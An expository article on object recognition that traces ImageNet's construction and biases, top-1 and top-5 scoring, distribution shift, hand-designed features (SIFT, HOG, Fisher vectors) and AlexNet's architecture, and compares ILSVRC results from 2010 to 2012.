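# Object recognition from hand-engineered features to convolutional networks and web-scale pretraining

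## The recognition task, ImageNet and the kinds of test

Object recognition is the task of naming what an image shows. For decades most systems relied on hand-designed features, which are numerical descriptions of image patches computed by rules people wrote. After 2012, convolutional networks, which learn their own filters from labelled photographs, replaced these systems. From 2021, many researchers turned to models trained on hundreds of millions of web images and the text found beside them. Each change raised the question of whether the new systems named more images correctly, and whether they still did so on images that differed from their training data. Much of the evidence on both points comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and from later test sets that reuse its classes.

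### Classification and its scoring

Researchers mostly test recognition through image classification, in which a model receives an image and a fixed list of classes and returns one class from the list. It does not return the object's location. In the harder task of detection, the model must find every object of the listed kinds and draw a box around each. Given a street photograph with two cars, a dog and a bicycle, a detection model should draw four boxes, while a classification model should return only the class named by the photograph's label.

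A photograph often shows several things on the list but has only one label. The yearly competition that *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) documents, known as ILSVRC, therefore let each model make five guesses per image. Suppose a picture of a fruit bowl has the label "strawberry", and a model's guesses, in order of confidence, are "Granny Smith", "strawberry", "lemon", "orange" and "fig". The model is wrong by top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first guess, but right by top-5 accuracy, which accepts the label anywhere among the five. If the first guess is correct on six images out of ten, and the label is among the other four guesses on three more, top-1 accuracy is 60% and top-5 accuracy is 90%. The corresponding error rates are 40% and 10%.

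A score of this kind is meaningful only if the model has not already learned the answers. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) traces machine learning's progress to "one simple trick", splitting data into parts. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to compare versions of the model and choose its settings. They are supposed to leave the test set untouched until the end.

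For ImageNet, the validation set has often served as the test set. The competition's organisers withheld the test labels, so most researchers both developed their models and reported their scores on the validation images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) uses "validation set" and "test set" interchangeably for ImageNet, and the wider literature largely does the same.

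### Building ImageNet

ImageNet began at Princeton University as an attempt to illustrate WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into "synsets" and links each synset to broader ones. Husky, for example, links to working dog, then to dog, and eventually to mammal. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, used the synsets as categories and wanted 500 to 1,000 clean images for each category, covering most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun synsets.

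The candidates came from web image search, where about one result in ten was correct at the time. Search engines also capped the number of results, usually at a few hundred to a thousand. To get past the cap, the group added words from parent synsets to its queries, searching for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, it had more than 10,000 candidates for an average synset.

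Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then sorted the images. They saw a set of candidate images, a definition of the synset and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the images that contained the object. The instructions encouraged them to accept an image even if the object was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered. When Recht and colleagues repeated the procedure a decade later, they kept the original layout of 48 images in a grid.

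Workers disagreed more about some categories than others. So for each synset, the group first had at least ten people vote on a sample of images, then estimated how likely an image was to be correct for each combination of yes and no votes. Two yes votes with no dissent meant 97% confidence for "cat" but only 83% for "Burmese cat". Workers then voted on each remaining image until it reached a set confidence level, so harder categories needed more votes. Independent checkers found 99.7% of labels correct across 80 randomly chosen synsets, though some wrong labels remain in the set that researchers use today.

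By 2009 the collection held 3.2 million images in 5,247 synsets. ILSVRC, which started in 2010, used a subset of 1,000 classes with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The classes include "volleyball", "geyser" and many breeds of dog. When researchers write "ImageNet" without qualification, they nearly always mean this subset.

### Centred objects and typical views

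Deng and colleagues set out to collect objects in varied positions, poses and settings. To measure the variety, they averaged all the photographs in a synset into one small picture and saved it without loss of detail. The more the photographs varied, the closer their average came to a grey blur with no recognisable shape, and the smaller the file. On four kinds of mammal, ImageNet was more varied than Caltech101, an earlier collection. This was an easy comparison, since Caltech101 was known for single objects in the middle of the frame. ImageNet was only about as varied as Caltech256, whose makers had aimed for more diversity.

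*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) names two biases that reduce variety in any collection of this type. Capture bias comes from photographers, who tend to photograph a given object in similar ways. Selection bias comes from how collectors choose images, for instance by keyword search. The two reinforce each other. Somebody who photographs a whippet usually points the camera at it, and a search for "whippet" is unlikely to find a picnic photograph with a whippet at the edge, because the title seldom mentions the dog.

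Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) measured the result in *Corner Cases*, using the boxes that annotators had drawn around objects in the validation images. Most box centres lie close to the centre of the image and very few lie in the corners, and in the average class the object takes up about half the frame. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* reports a lower average, 35.8% of the image area, probably because the two calculations weight images with several objects differently. The usual way of preparing images depends on objects being large and central. As *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) describes it, software shrinks the image until its shorter side measures 256 pixels and then keeps only the central square of 224 by 224. This discards nearly half of a photograph in the common 3:2 format, but usually does no harm because the object is in the middle.

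Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) point out in *ObjectNet* that ImageNet also often shows objects against their typical backgrounds, from few viewpoints and in few rotations. Search engines and photographers explain some of this, but Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, trace a good part of it to the sorting step. A worker who sees the picture can pass over a chair that does not look much like a chair, which would be impossible when choosing by caption alone.

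To test the idea, they rebuilt ImageNet without anyone looking at the images. They started from LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs, and kept an image if its text contained the name of an ImageNet class and was close in meaning to WordNet's definition of that class. The resulting set, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 of the 1,000 classes. In almost two-thirds of the classes, the LAIONet images resembled one another significantly less than ImageNet's did.

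LAION also differs from ImageNet in other ways, so this comparison cannot establish the cause by itself. A second comparison comes closer because it keeps the source fixed and changes only how strictly people selected the images. Recht and colleagues had made three versions of a replica of the validation set from the same pool of photographs. The versions differed in the share of workers who had picked each image. Shirali and Hardt found that the version with the least agreement was the most varied and looked most like LAIONet, and that the images grew more alike as agreement increased. One weakness in their argument is that the pictures did have some influence on what entered LAION, because its makers had used a model to discard pairs whose image and text matched poorly. But that filter should, if anything, have made LAIONet more uniform, so it would not explain the difference.

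### Why a high score may not carry over

Researchers want to know a model's error on all images of a certain kind, including those nobody has taken yet. Recht and colleagues write this error as L(D), where D is the distribution, meaning the whole process that produces labelled images: the websites, the years, the search terms, the workers and their instructions. Nobody can measure L(D) directly, so researchers estimate it with L(S), the error on a test set S, which is a finite sample from D.

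Now suppose someone collects a new test set S′ by a slightly different process D′, and the model makes more errors on it. The increase has three parts:

L(S′) − L(S) = [L(D) − L(S)] + [L(D′) − L(D)] + [L(S′) − L(D′)]

The last bracket is the sampling error in the new test set, and it is small. With 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either side of the score. The first bracket is the effect of reuse. If developers have spent years choosing whichever settings scored best on S, the score on S may overstate how accurate their models are on new images of the same kind. The middle bracket is the effect of a real difference between the two kinds of image, which can be large even when both sets are correctly labelled and come from the same website. Recht and colleagues found, for example, that models classified photographs more accurately when more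 workers had picked them.

Before convolutional networks became dominant, Torralba and Efros showed how much a classifier's performance can depend on whether its training and test images come from the same collection. They trained a classifier to pick out images containing cars on each of six collections, including ImageNet, and tested every classifier on all six. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images with cars above those without. It averaged 53.4% when the training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5% when they did not. For the classifier trained on ImageNet, it fell from 57.4% to 34.4%.

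In a companion experiment, they trained a program to guess which of twelve collections an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for blind guessing. When they used only cropped images of cars from five collections, it was still right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. ImageNet's cars tended to be racing cars, and Caltech101's tended to be shown from the side. The classifiers in these experiments used hand-designed features, so the size of the drop doesn't tell us how large it would be for later networks. But the collections differ regardless of the model, and any model trained on one of them can learn its peculiarities.

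A model may well score higher on a test by relying on the background. Fatima and colleagues give the example of sea lions, which photographers usually capture near water. A model that treats water as a sign of sea lions will gain accuracy on any test set with the same pattern, and no one could tell from its score that it does this. It may then fail to recognize a sea lion in a car park.

### Distribution shift, natural and synthetic

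A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a model learned from and the images it is tested on. Test images of the same kind as the training set are in-distribution, and those of a different kind are out-of-distribution. For a model trained on ImageNet, the ordinary validation set is the in-distribution test.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) divides shifts into two types. A natural shift uses only unmodified images, collected in a different way or place. LAIONet is a natural shift made up of ordinary web pictures, chosen by caption and labelled with ImageNet's class names. A synthetic shift deliberately alters existing images, for instance by adding computer-generated fog to the validation photographs.

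The fog test keeps the same photographs and labels, so any loss of accuracy must come from the fog, which the experimenter can thicken gradually. Real scenes, however, vary in lighting, composition and type of object, often all at once, and no formula describes that variation. Natural shifts include it, but they leave the cause of a drop in accuracy uncertain.

Comparisons between test sets also need more care to be fair. The two sets should cover the same classes. ObjectNet, a set of household objects that workers photographed in their own homes, shares only 113 classes with ImageNet, so Taori and colleagues compare models on those classes alone. The labels also have to be right, or a fall in accuracy may reflect bad labels, which can be hard to rule out. Shirali and Hardt report that models trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 percentage points lower on LAIONet, whose labels no person had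 checked. Their main evidence that the set is sound is that a model trained on image–text pairs scored within about two points on both sets. This is decent evidence that LAIONet is not simply mislabelled or harder, though the text-reading half of the model had helped to choose the images, as they acknowledge.

### Accuracy and the loss of accuracy

How accurate a model is and how much accuracy it loses under a shift are separate matters, and the ranking of two models can depend on which of them a researcher has in mind. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with an invented pair. The first model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one. The second scores 90% and 76%. Anyone who simply wants the most correct answers on the shifted images should take the second model, by a single point. But it has lost 14 points on the way and the first has lost only 5, and for that reason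 Taori and colleagues call the first model more robust. (A fall from 90% to 76% is 14 percentage points, or about 16 per cent of the original accuracy. The two ways of counting are easy to confuse.)

Subtraction is still a rough measure of robustness, because a model's standard accuracy partly predicts its accuracy on shifted images. If better models generally do better on both tests, a higher score on shifted images may only mean that the model is better overall. Taori and colleagues therefore measure how far a model's shifted accuracy exceeds what its standard accuracy would predict, and they call the excess effective robustness. By this measure, a new design or training method that raises both scores in the usual proportion improves accuracy but not robustness.

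## Recognition with hand-designed features: SIFT, HOG and Fisher vectors

Between about 2004 and 2011, the leading systems for classifying photographs generally computed hand-designed features for many small patches of an image, combined them into one long vector (a list of numbers), and gave the vector to a classifier. Only the classifier learned from the class labels. Designers tried to make the features insensitive to irrelevant changes, such as changes in the brightness of the light, so part of a system's robustness was built in before training.

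### SIFT

Raw brightness values describe an image patch poorly because they all change when a cloud covers the sun or the camera moves a little. SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, instead uses gradients, which measure how strongly and in which direction brightness changes at each point. David Lowe published a first version in 1999 and a fuller, more stable one in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004).

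SIFT first chooses which points to describe. It blurs the image by increasing amounts and subtracts each blurred copy from the next. Each resulting difference image highlights spots of a particular size. A pixel becomes a candidate if its value is higher or lower than all 26 of its neighbours: eight in the same difference image and nine in each of the two adjacent ones. SIFT then discards candidates with little contrast and those along straight edges, whose exact position is uncertain. In one small photograph, this left 536 of 832 candidates as keypoints. An image of 500 by 500 pixels typically has about 2,000 keypoints.

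The level of blur at which a keypoint appears gives its scale. If the camera moves back until an object looks half as large, the same spot should appear at half the scale, and SIFT will measure a patch half as wide. To handle rotation, SIFT sorts the gradients around the keypoint into 36 directions and takes the strongest as the dominant orientation. It measures all other directions relative to that one, so turning the photograph should hardly affect the result.

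SIFT then samples gradients on a 16×16 grid around the keypoint and divides the grid into a 4×4 array of cells. In each cell it sums the gradient strengths in eight directions, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. These sums don't record where in the cell a gradient lay, so an edge can move by up to four samples and still count towards the same number. Larger cells would tolerate larger shifts but make different patches look more alike. Lowe tested descriptors with different numbers of cells on flat surfaces tilted by 50 degrees. A single cell distinguished patches very poorly, and descriptors with more than 4×4 cells could do worse because they were more sensitive to distortion.

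The last step deals with lighting. Adding the same amount to every pixel leaves the gradients unchanged, since they are differences between pixel values. Doubling the contrast doubles every gradient, and SIFT cancels this by scaling the vector of 128 numbers to length 1. Uneven light on a solid object is harder to correct because it strengthens some gradients more than others. Lowe partly corrected for this by capping each number at 0.2 and rescaling the vector.

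Lowe used these descriptors to find particular objects. His program compared each keypoint in a new image with a database of keypoints from known objects, and looked for at least three matches that agreed on an object's position, size and orientation. It found a toy train and a frog in a cluttered scene where other objects partly covered them. It had more trouble with changes in viewpoint, recognising flat, textured surfaces turned by up to about 50 degrees but solid objects only up to about 30, because turning a solid object hides some surfaces and reveals others. It also made no allowance for objects that bend. It recognised only the individual objects in its database, whereas a classifier has to label different trains as trains even when they share few exact details.

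### HOG and deformable parts

In *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, Dalal and Triggs (2005) wanted to find any person in an image, whatever their clothes or build. Their descriptor, HOG, covers a whole window instead of isolated keypoints. The standard window is 64 pixels wide and 128 tall, about the proportions of a standing person. It contains 8 columns and 16 rows of 8×8-pixel cells, and each cell holds a histogram of gradient strength in nine directions.

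HOG then groups the cells into blocks of 2×2 and normalizes the contrast within each block. Neighbouring blocks are one cell apart, so they overlap, and the window holds 7 across and 15 down, or 105 in total. Each block has 4 × 9 = 36 numbers, which gives 105 × 36 = 3,780 for the whole window, compared with 128 × 9 = 1,152 without the overlap. Most cells enter the vector four times, each time scaled against different neighbours, which limits the effect of a shadow across part of the figure. Dalal and Triggs found that this overlapping normalization improved accuracy, as did fine gradients and fairly coarse cells, which allow an arm or a leg to move by a few pixels.

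HOG does not correct for rotation, so a person lying down produces a very different vector from one standing up. A detector handles differences in position and size by moving the window across the image and across enlarged and reduced copies of it, classifying the contents each time. The method performed almost perfectly on an existing set of pedestrian photographs, so Dalal and Triggs assembled a harder one with more than 1,800 annotated people in varied poses and settings.

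A single HOG template is still rigid. The deformable part model, which Felzenszwalb, McAllester and Ramanan published in 2008, combines a coarse template for the whole object with finer templates for its parts. Each part may move away from its usual place, with a penalty that grows with the distance. The detector looks for the arrangement with the highest score, which is the total quality of the template matches minus the penalties. A horse with its head lowered can therefore still score well, but front and side views of a horse need different templates. Torralba and Efros described this as the best detector available in 2011, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* reports that two teams still used it to locate objects in the 2012 competition.

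### From patches to a single vector

To classify a whole photograph, a system had to turn a varying number of patches into a vector of fixed length. Lecture slides from Inria (2011), the French computing research institute, describe the usual method, called a bag of visual words. A later version of the slides credits it to Csurka and colleagues (2004). The system first collects descriptors from many training images and groups similar ones into clusters. The centre of each cluster is a "visual word". For a new image, the system assigns every patch to its nearest word and counts how often each word occurs. With 1,000 words, every photograph becomes 1,000 counts, whatever its size.

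These systems used SIFT differently from Lowe. The Inria slides recommend taking patches at several sizes on a regular grid, such as every six pixels, because keypoints can miss useful parts of the image. They also caution that tolerance of rotation is often excessive. People usually hold a camera level, so knowing that an edge is horizontal helps identify what the photograph shows, and a descriptor that ignores rotation loses this information.

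Counting words also discards position. Shuffling the patches of a trolleybus photograph would leave the counts unchanged. This makes the method very tolerant of movement and deformation, but the counts don't record whether the wheels are below the windows. Spatial pyramids restore some of the layout by describing several regions separately and joining the results. The team from Xerox Research Centre Europe, which came second in the 2010 competition, used eight regions: the whole image, its top, middle and bottom bands, and its four quarters. However, the vector then changes when an object moves from one region to another. This probably did little harm to results on the standard test, because the object is mostly in the middle of ImageNet photographs.

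### Fisher vectors

*Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, by Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, reports that assigning patches to visual words was the most common approach. This approach treats all patches with the same word as identical. The Fisher vector, which the Xerox team used, also records how those patches differ from the typical patch in their cluster.

It replaces the words with a Gaussian mixture model, which consists of K overlapping bell-shaped clusters. Each cluster i has a weight w, a mean μ and a spread σ, with μ and σ set separately for each of the D numbers in a descriptor. A patch can belong partly to several clusters, and γ is the share of patch t that belongs to cluster i. For an image with T patches, x₁ to x_T, Sánchez and Perronnin, in *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*, compute two sets of values for each cluster:

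mean part = 1/(T√wᵢ) × Σₜ γₜ(i) × (xₜ − μᵢ)/σᵢ

spread part = 1/(T√(2wᵢ)) × Σₜ γₜ(i) × [(xₜ − μᵢ)²/σᵢ² − 1]

The mean part of the Fisher vector shows whether the image's patches tend to lie above or below the cluster's mean, and the spread part shows whether they are more or less scattered than usual. For example, suppose each descriptor is a single number and a cluster has mean 10 and spread 2. One image has patches at 11, 12 and 13, and another has patches at 7, 8 and 9. A bag of visual words counts three patches in both cases. In the Fisher vector, the sum in the mean part is +3 for the first image and −3 for the second, while the spread part is the same for both.

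Each of the K clusters contributes D values to each of the vector's two parts, so the vector has 2KD numbers. The Xerox system used 256 clusters and shortened SIFT's 128 numbers to 64, which gives 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768. Eight regions per photograph bring the total to 262,144 numbers, or about one megabyte. A bag of 256 visual words would have only 256 numbers per region. The Fisher vector's advantage is not entirely due to its length. *Aggregating local image descriptors into compact codes* (Jégou, Perronnin and colleagues, 2012) found that Fisher vectors did better than visual words in image search at any given length.

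The method also partly suppresses background clutter. The mixture model fits the patches that are common across all images, so those patches largely cancel out in the sums. But the more background a photograph contains, the weaker the object's contribution, so the same object gives a different vector at a different size. Perronnin, Sánchez and Mensink (2010), in *Improving the Fisher Kernel for Large-Scale Image Classification*, reduced this effect by scaling every vector to the same length. Distinctive scenery, such as the overhead wires above a trolleybus, remains a problem because its patches enter the same sums as the object's, and the vector does not record which patches came from which.

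### The linear classifier

The final stage uses linear support vector machines (SVMs), one for each class. Each SVM learns a constant b and a list of weights w, with one weight for each number in the image's vector x. It scores the image as w·x + b, the weighted sum of the vector's numbers plus the constant. With 1,000 classes, each image gets 1,000 scores, and the classes with the five highest scores are the system's five guesses.

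Training looks for the weights that minimise

(λ/2)‖w‖² + max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)),

with the second term added up over all training images. Here y is +1 if the image belongs to the class and −1 if it does not. An image adds nothing to the total once its score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. If it falls short, training adjusts the weights to raise or lower its score. The first term keeps the weights small, which discourages the classifier from relying heavily on a few numbers, and λ sets how much this matters.

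Many earlier systems used non-linear SVMs, which can draw curved boundaries between classes. Yang, Yu and colleagues, in *Linear Spatial Pyramid Matching Using Sparse Coding for Image Classification*, estimate that the time needed to train one grows with between the square and the cube of the number of images. ImageNet's training set is about 120 times as large as that of PASCAL VOC, a popular earlier benchmark with roughly 10,000 images, so by that estimate training would take at least 14,400 times as long. Linear SVMs avoid this growth, but they need long feature vectors to separate the classes.

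Sánchez and Perronnin showed that the benefit of long vectors depends on the amount of data. When they lengthened the vectors by raising the number of clusters from 16 to 256, top-5 accuracy rose from 97.5% to 98.2% on groups of 10 ImageNet classes (where chance alone gives 50%) and from 32.7% to 46.2% on all 1,000 classes. Longer vectors also gained more from extra training data. In an experiment with Flickr photographs, increasing the training set from 45,000 images to 926,000 improved average precision by 0.6 points with 16 clusters and by 5.3 with 256.

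### The competitions of 2010 and 2011

Eleven teams entered the first ILSVRC, in 2010. A team from NEC Laboratories, the University of Illinois and Rutgers won with a top-5 error of 28.2%. Xerox followed with 33.6% and the University of Tokyo with 44.6%. The best entry that searched for the most similar training images instead of learning a classifier had an error of 61%, according to ImageNet's comparison of methods.

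*Large-scale Image Classification* (Lin, Lv and colleagues, 2011) describes the winning system. It computed HOG on a grid of patches, together with local binary patterns, which describe texture by comparing pixels with their neighbours. (The official results list SIFT instead of HOG, but the winners' paper names HOG throughout.) It then encoded the patches in two ways. One represented each patch as a mixture of its nearest visual words, typically 20. The other, like the Fisher vector, recorded how each patch differed from its visual word. The system also used spatial pyramids and linear SVMs.

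Much of the winning margin came from training separate classifiers on six sets of features and adding their scores. *ImageNet classification* (2010), the team's competition slides, reports a top-5 accuracy of about 65% for the best single set and 71.8% for the combination. In ImageNet's official results, an entry from the same team that used only one of the two encodings had an error of 34.6%, slightly worse than Xerox's.

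The winning system's top-5 accuracy varied widely between classes. It was 99.3% on odometers and 98.0% on monarch butterflies, but 14.0% on the China tree and 20.0% on the logwood tree. Most of its ten worst classes were trees. Odometers look much the same in every photograph, but trees have no fixed outline, and their species differ mainly in details of leaf and bark.

Only four teams entered in 2011. Xerox won with an error of 25.8%, ahead of the University of Amsterdam and its partners at 31.0%. The winning system used Fisher vectors, linear SVMs and a compression method that splits each vector into short pieces and replaces each with the closest entry in a learned table. The compression reduced storage by a factor of 64 or more with little loss of accuracy, which made it practical to train on much longer vectors.

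The competition changed its test images between the two years, so the winning scores are not strictly comparable, but Sánchez and Perronnin also tested their method on the 2010 images. They used ten times as many patches as in their earlier experiments, with 1,024 clusters and four regions giving a vector of 524,288 numbers. Top-5 accuracy was 67.9%, or 74.3% with colour descriptors added. The higher figure beat the 2010 winner by 2.5 percentage points, a modest gain for a year's work that came largely from scaling up existing methods. ImageNet (2012) reports that the winning error fell to about 16% in 2012, when a convolutional network entered.

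### Dependence on one collection

The same methods depended heavily on where their training images came from. Torralba and Efros, whose results for classifying cars appear above, ran their full experiment on two objects, cars and people, and two tasks, classification and detection. The classifiers used visual words with a non-linear SVM, and the detectors used HOG with a linear one. Each classifier learned from 500 images that contained the object and 2,000 that did not, and each detector from 100 and 1,000 examples. The six collections were ImageNet, PASCAL VOC 2007, SUN09, LabelMe, Caltech101 and MSRC. The mean results, in average precision, were:

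| Task | Same collection | Other collections | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, classification | 53.4% | 27.5% | 25.9 |
| Cars, detection | 72.4% | 44.8% | 27.6 |
| People, classification | 43.7% | 23.4% | 20.3 |
| People, detection | 71.1% | 45.6% | 25.5 |

(The paper prints the relative fall for car detection as 48%, but its own averages make it 38%.)

Results for a single training collection can be misleading because some test sets are much easier than others. The person classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7% on ImageNet but averaged 33.9% on the other test sets. It did well on Caltech101 and MSRC, where people are easy to spot. The overall averages avoid this problem because every test set counts equally in both columns. For each of the six test sets, in all four tasks, training on the same collection also beat the average of training on the other five. The test samples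 were small, with only 10 positive examples per run in detection, but Torralba and Efros averaged over 20 runs and the pattern is very consistent. The classifiers used no neural networks, so dependence on a single dataset predates deep learning.

Some of the difference came from the images without the object. A classifier for boats may rely on water, as in the sea lion example, unless these images include plenty of rivers and lakes without boats. Torralba and Efros tested this effect by keeping each collection's own cars but drawing the test images without cars from all six collections. Average precision fell from 67.6% to 53.8% for the detector trained on SUN09, and it also fell for those trained on LabelMe and PASCAL. It did not fall for the ImageNet detector, probably because ImageNet's images without cars were already varied.

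They also estimated how much an example from one collection is worth on another, by comparing how many of each a detector needs to reach the same score. In every comparison, an example from another collection was worth less than one from the collection used for testing. For finding cars in PASCAL, one ImageNet example was worth 0.40 of a PASCAL example, one LabelMe example was worth 0.26, and Caltech101 examples were worth nothing. They estimated that a researcher with 1,250 PASCAL cars would need ten times as much PASCAL data, or about 50,000 LabelMe examples, to raise average precision by about 10 points.

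Torralba and Efros considered whether the features were to blame. People grow up in limited surroundings and still recognise objects elsewhere, so a better algorithm might learn more from the same images, but only up to a point. If every car in a collection is a racing car seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm could learn from it that a family saloon seen from the side is also a car. SIFT and HOG could compensate for a darker photograph or an edge that had moved a few pixels, but not for differences in which cars the collections showed and from which side.

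## AlexNet and the move to convolutional networks

In the winning systems of 2010 and 2011, only the final classifier learned from the labels, whereas a convolutional network also learns its features from them. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered such a network, now known as AlexNet, in ILSVRC 2012 and beat the runner-up by almost ten percentage points. A year later most teams entered convolutional networks, and the winning error kept falling until the last competition in 2017.

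### Convolution, pooling and learning

A convolutional layer consists of filters, which are small grids of weights. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant. It then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation. For example, a filter with weights −1, 0 and 1 and a constant of 0, applied to a row of pixels with brightness 10, 10, 10, 50 and 50, gives 0, 40 and 40 at its three positions, so it detects the step from dark to light. HOG measures gradients in much the same way, but people chose its weights, whereas a convolutional network starts from random weights and adjusts them in training.

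Each filter uses the same weights at every position, so one that responds to an edge at the top of an image also responds to the same kind of edge at the bottom. Its outputs form a grid called a feature map. Filters in the next layer cover patches of several feature maps and can respond to combinations of features, such as two edges that meet at a corner.

Two operations often follow a convolution. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes max(0, x), which turns negative values into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without a non-linear step like this, a stack of layers could do no more than a single weighted sum. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of a feature map. This shrinks the map and lets a pattern move slightly without changing the output, as the cells of SIFT and HOG do.

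The last layers are usually fully connected, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of all the values in the layer below. The final one gives a score z for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training minimises the loss L, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the first class is correct, the loss is about 0.41. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is that class's probability minus 1 (−0.335). For each of the other scores, it is that class's probability (0.245 and 0.090). Training therefore reduces the loss by raising the first score and lowering the other two.

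Backpropagation works out what this means for every weight. Starting at the top, it uses the chain rule to turn the derivatives for one layer's outputs into derivatives for that layer's weights and for the outputs of the layer below, and continues down to the first filters. Each weight w then takes a small step against its derivative:

w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. A label such as "whippet" can thus alter even the filters that detect edges.

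### Earlier networks, ImageNet and GPUs

These ideas were decades old by 2012. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) trace them to Kunihiko Fukushima's "neocognitron", a layered model inspired by biology that tolerated shifts in position but had no method for learning from labels. Yann LeCun and colleagues then showed that backpropagation could train such a network. Their LeNet networks, developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories between 1988 and 1998, read handwritten digits in small greyscale images, and cash machines used them to read cheques. Convolutional networks later went out of fashion as support vector machines became popular.

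ImageNet supplied enough labelled photographs to train a much larger network. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton note that until recently, labelled datasets had contained tens of thousands of images, while ILSVRC had 1.2 million. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many multiplications in parallel, made the computation practical. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each, and its makers expected that faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone would improve its results.

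### AlexNet layer by layer

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11×11 pixels in the red, green and blue channels. The filters move 4 pixels at a time. The paper gives the input as 224×224 pixels, but the layer sizes are consistent only with 227×227, which Girshick's group used in its copy of the network. Each filter then has (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions along each side, so the layer outputs 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 numbers.

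Each filter has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights and one constant, so the whole layer has 96 × 364 = 34,944 parameters. A fully connected layer with the same input and output would need about 45 billion. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the network:

| Layer | Filters or units | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 96 of 11×11×3 | 55×55×96 | 34,944 |
| Convolution 2 | 256 of 5×5×48 | 27×27×256 | 307,456 |
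| Convolution 3 | 384 of 3×3×256 | 13×13×384 | 885,120 |
| Convolution 4 | 384 of 3×3×192 | 13×13×384 | 663,936 |
| Convolution 5 | 256 of 3×3×192 | 13×13×256 | 442,624 |
| Fully connected 6 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 37,752,832 |
| Fully connected 7 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16,781,312 |
| Fully connected 8 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,097,000 |

AlexNet has just under 61 million parameters. Max pooling after the first, second and fifth layers reduces the width of the feature maps from 55 to 27, from 27 to 13 and from 13 to 6, so the sixth layer has 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 inputs. The weights on those inputs account for more than 60% of the parameters, and the five convolutional layers together account for less than 4%.

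AlexNet did not fit on one GPU, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of the filters on each of two. Filters in the second, fourth and fifth convolutional layers receive only the feature maps on their own GPU, so they are half as deep as the previous layer's output. The third convolutional layer and the fully connected layers receive input from both GPUs.

After training, many first-layer filters detect edges at particular angles or contrasts between colours, so the network learns something close to the gradients of SIFT and HOG without being designed to. Units in higher layers respond to much larger areas, up to 195×195 pixels. Girshick and colleagues ran about 10 million image regions through their copy of the network and examined the regions that activated a given unit most strongly. Some units responded to people or text, others to arrays of dots or shiny reflections.

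With so many parameters, AlexNet could partly memorise its training photographs. To counter this, its makers trained it on random 224×224 crops of 256×256 images and on mirror images of those crops. By their count, this multiplied the training set by 2,048, though the copies were very similar. They also varied the colour and intensity of the light in the images. The other main precaution was dropout, which sets each output of the first two fully connected layers to zero with probability one half for every training image, so no unit can rely on the presence of any other particular unit. At test time all units are active, and the network halves their outputs to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted substantially.

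### Accuracy on the same training data

ImageNet's official results for 2012 list two AlexNet entries. One used only the competition's training images and had a top-5 error of 16.4%. The other also used images from the wider ImageNet collection and had 15.3%. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that combined Fisher vectors from several kinds of feature, had 26.2%. The fairer comparison is between 16.4% and 26.2%, a gap of 9.8 points, though the AlexNet paper's abstract compares 15.3% with 26.2%. Oxford and Xerox, which also used the older Fisher vector method, were within a point of the Tokyo team, at 27.0% and 27.1%.

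AlexNet beat the runner-up on nearly all the classes, according to ImageNet's analysis. It was 52 points more accurate on weasels and 39 points more accurate on Great Danes. The runner-up's largest leads were only about 6 points, on classes such as fountains, jigsaw puzzles and chainlink fences. Pictures of jigsaw puzzles and chainlink fences repeat one pattern throughout, which may suit the runner-up's method, which pools statistics over patches.

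A table in the AlexNet paper gives a cleaner comparison with the Fisher-vector system of Sánchez and Perronnin. It uses the ILSVRC-2010 data, for which the test labels were public:

| System | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 winner (sparse coding) | 47.1% | 28.2% |
| SIFT and Fisher vectors | 45.7% | 25.7% |
| AlexNet | 37.5% | 17.0% |

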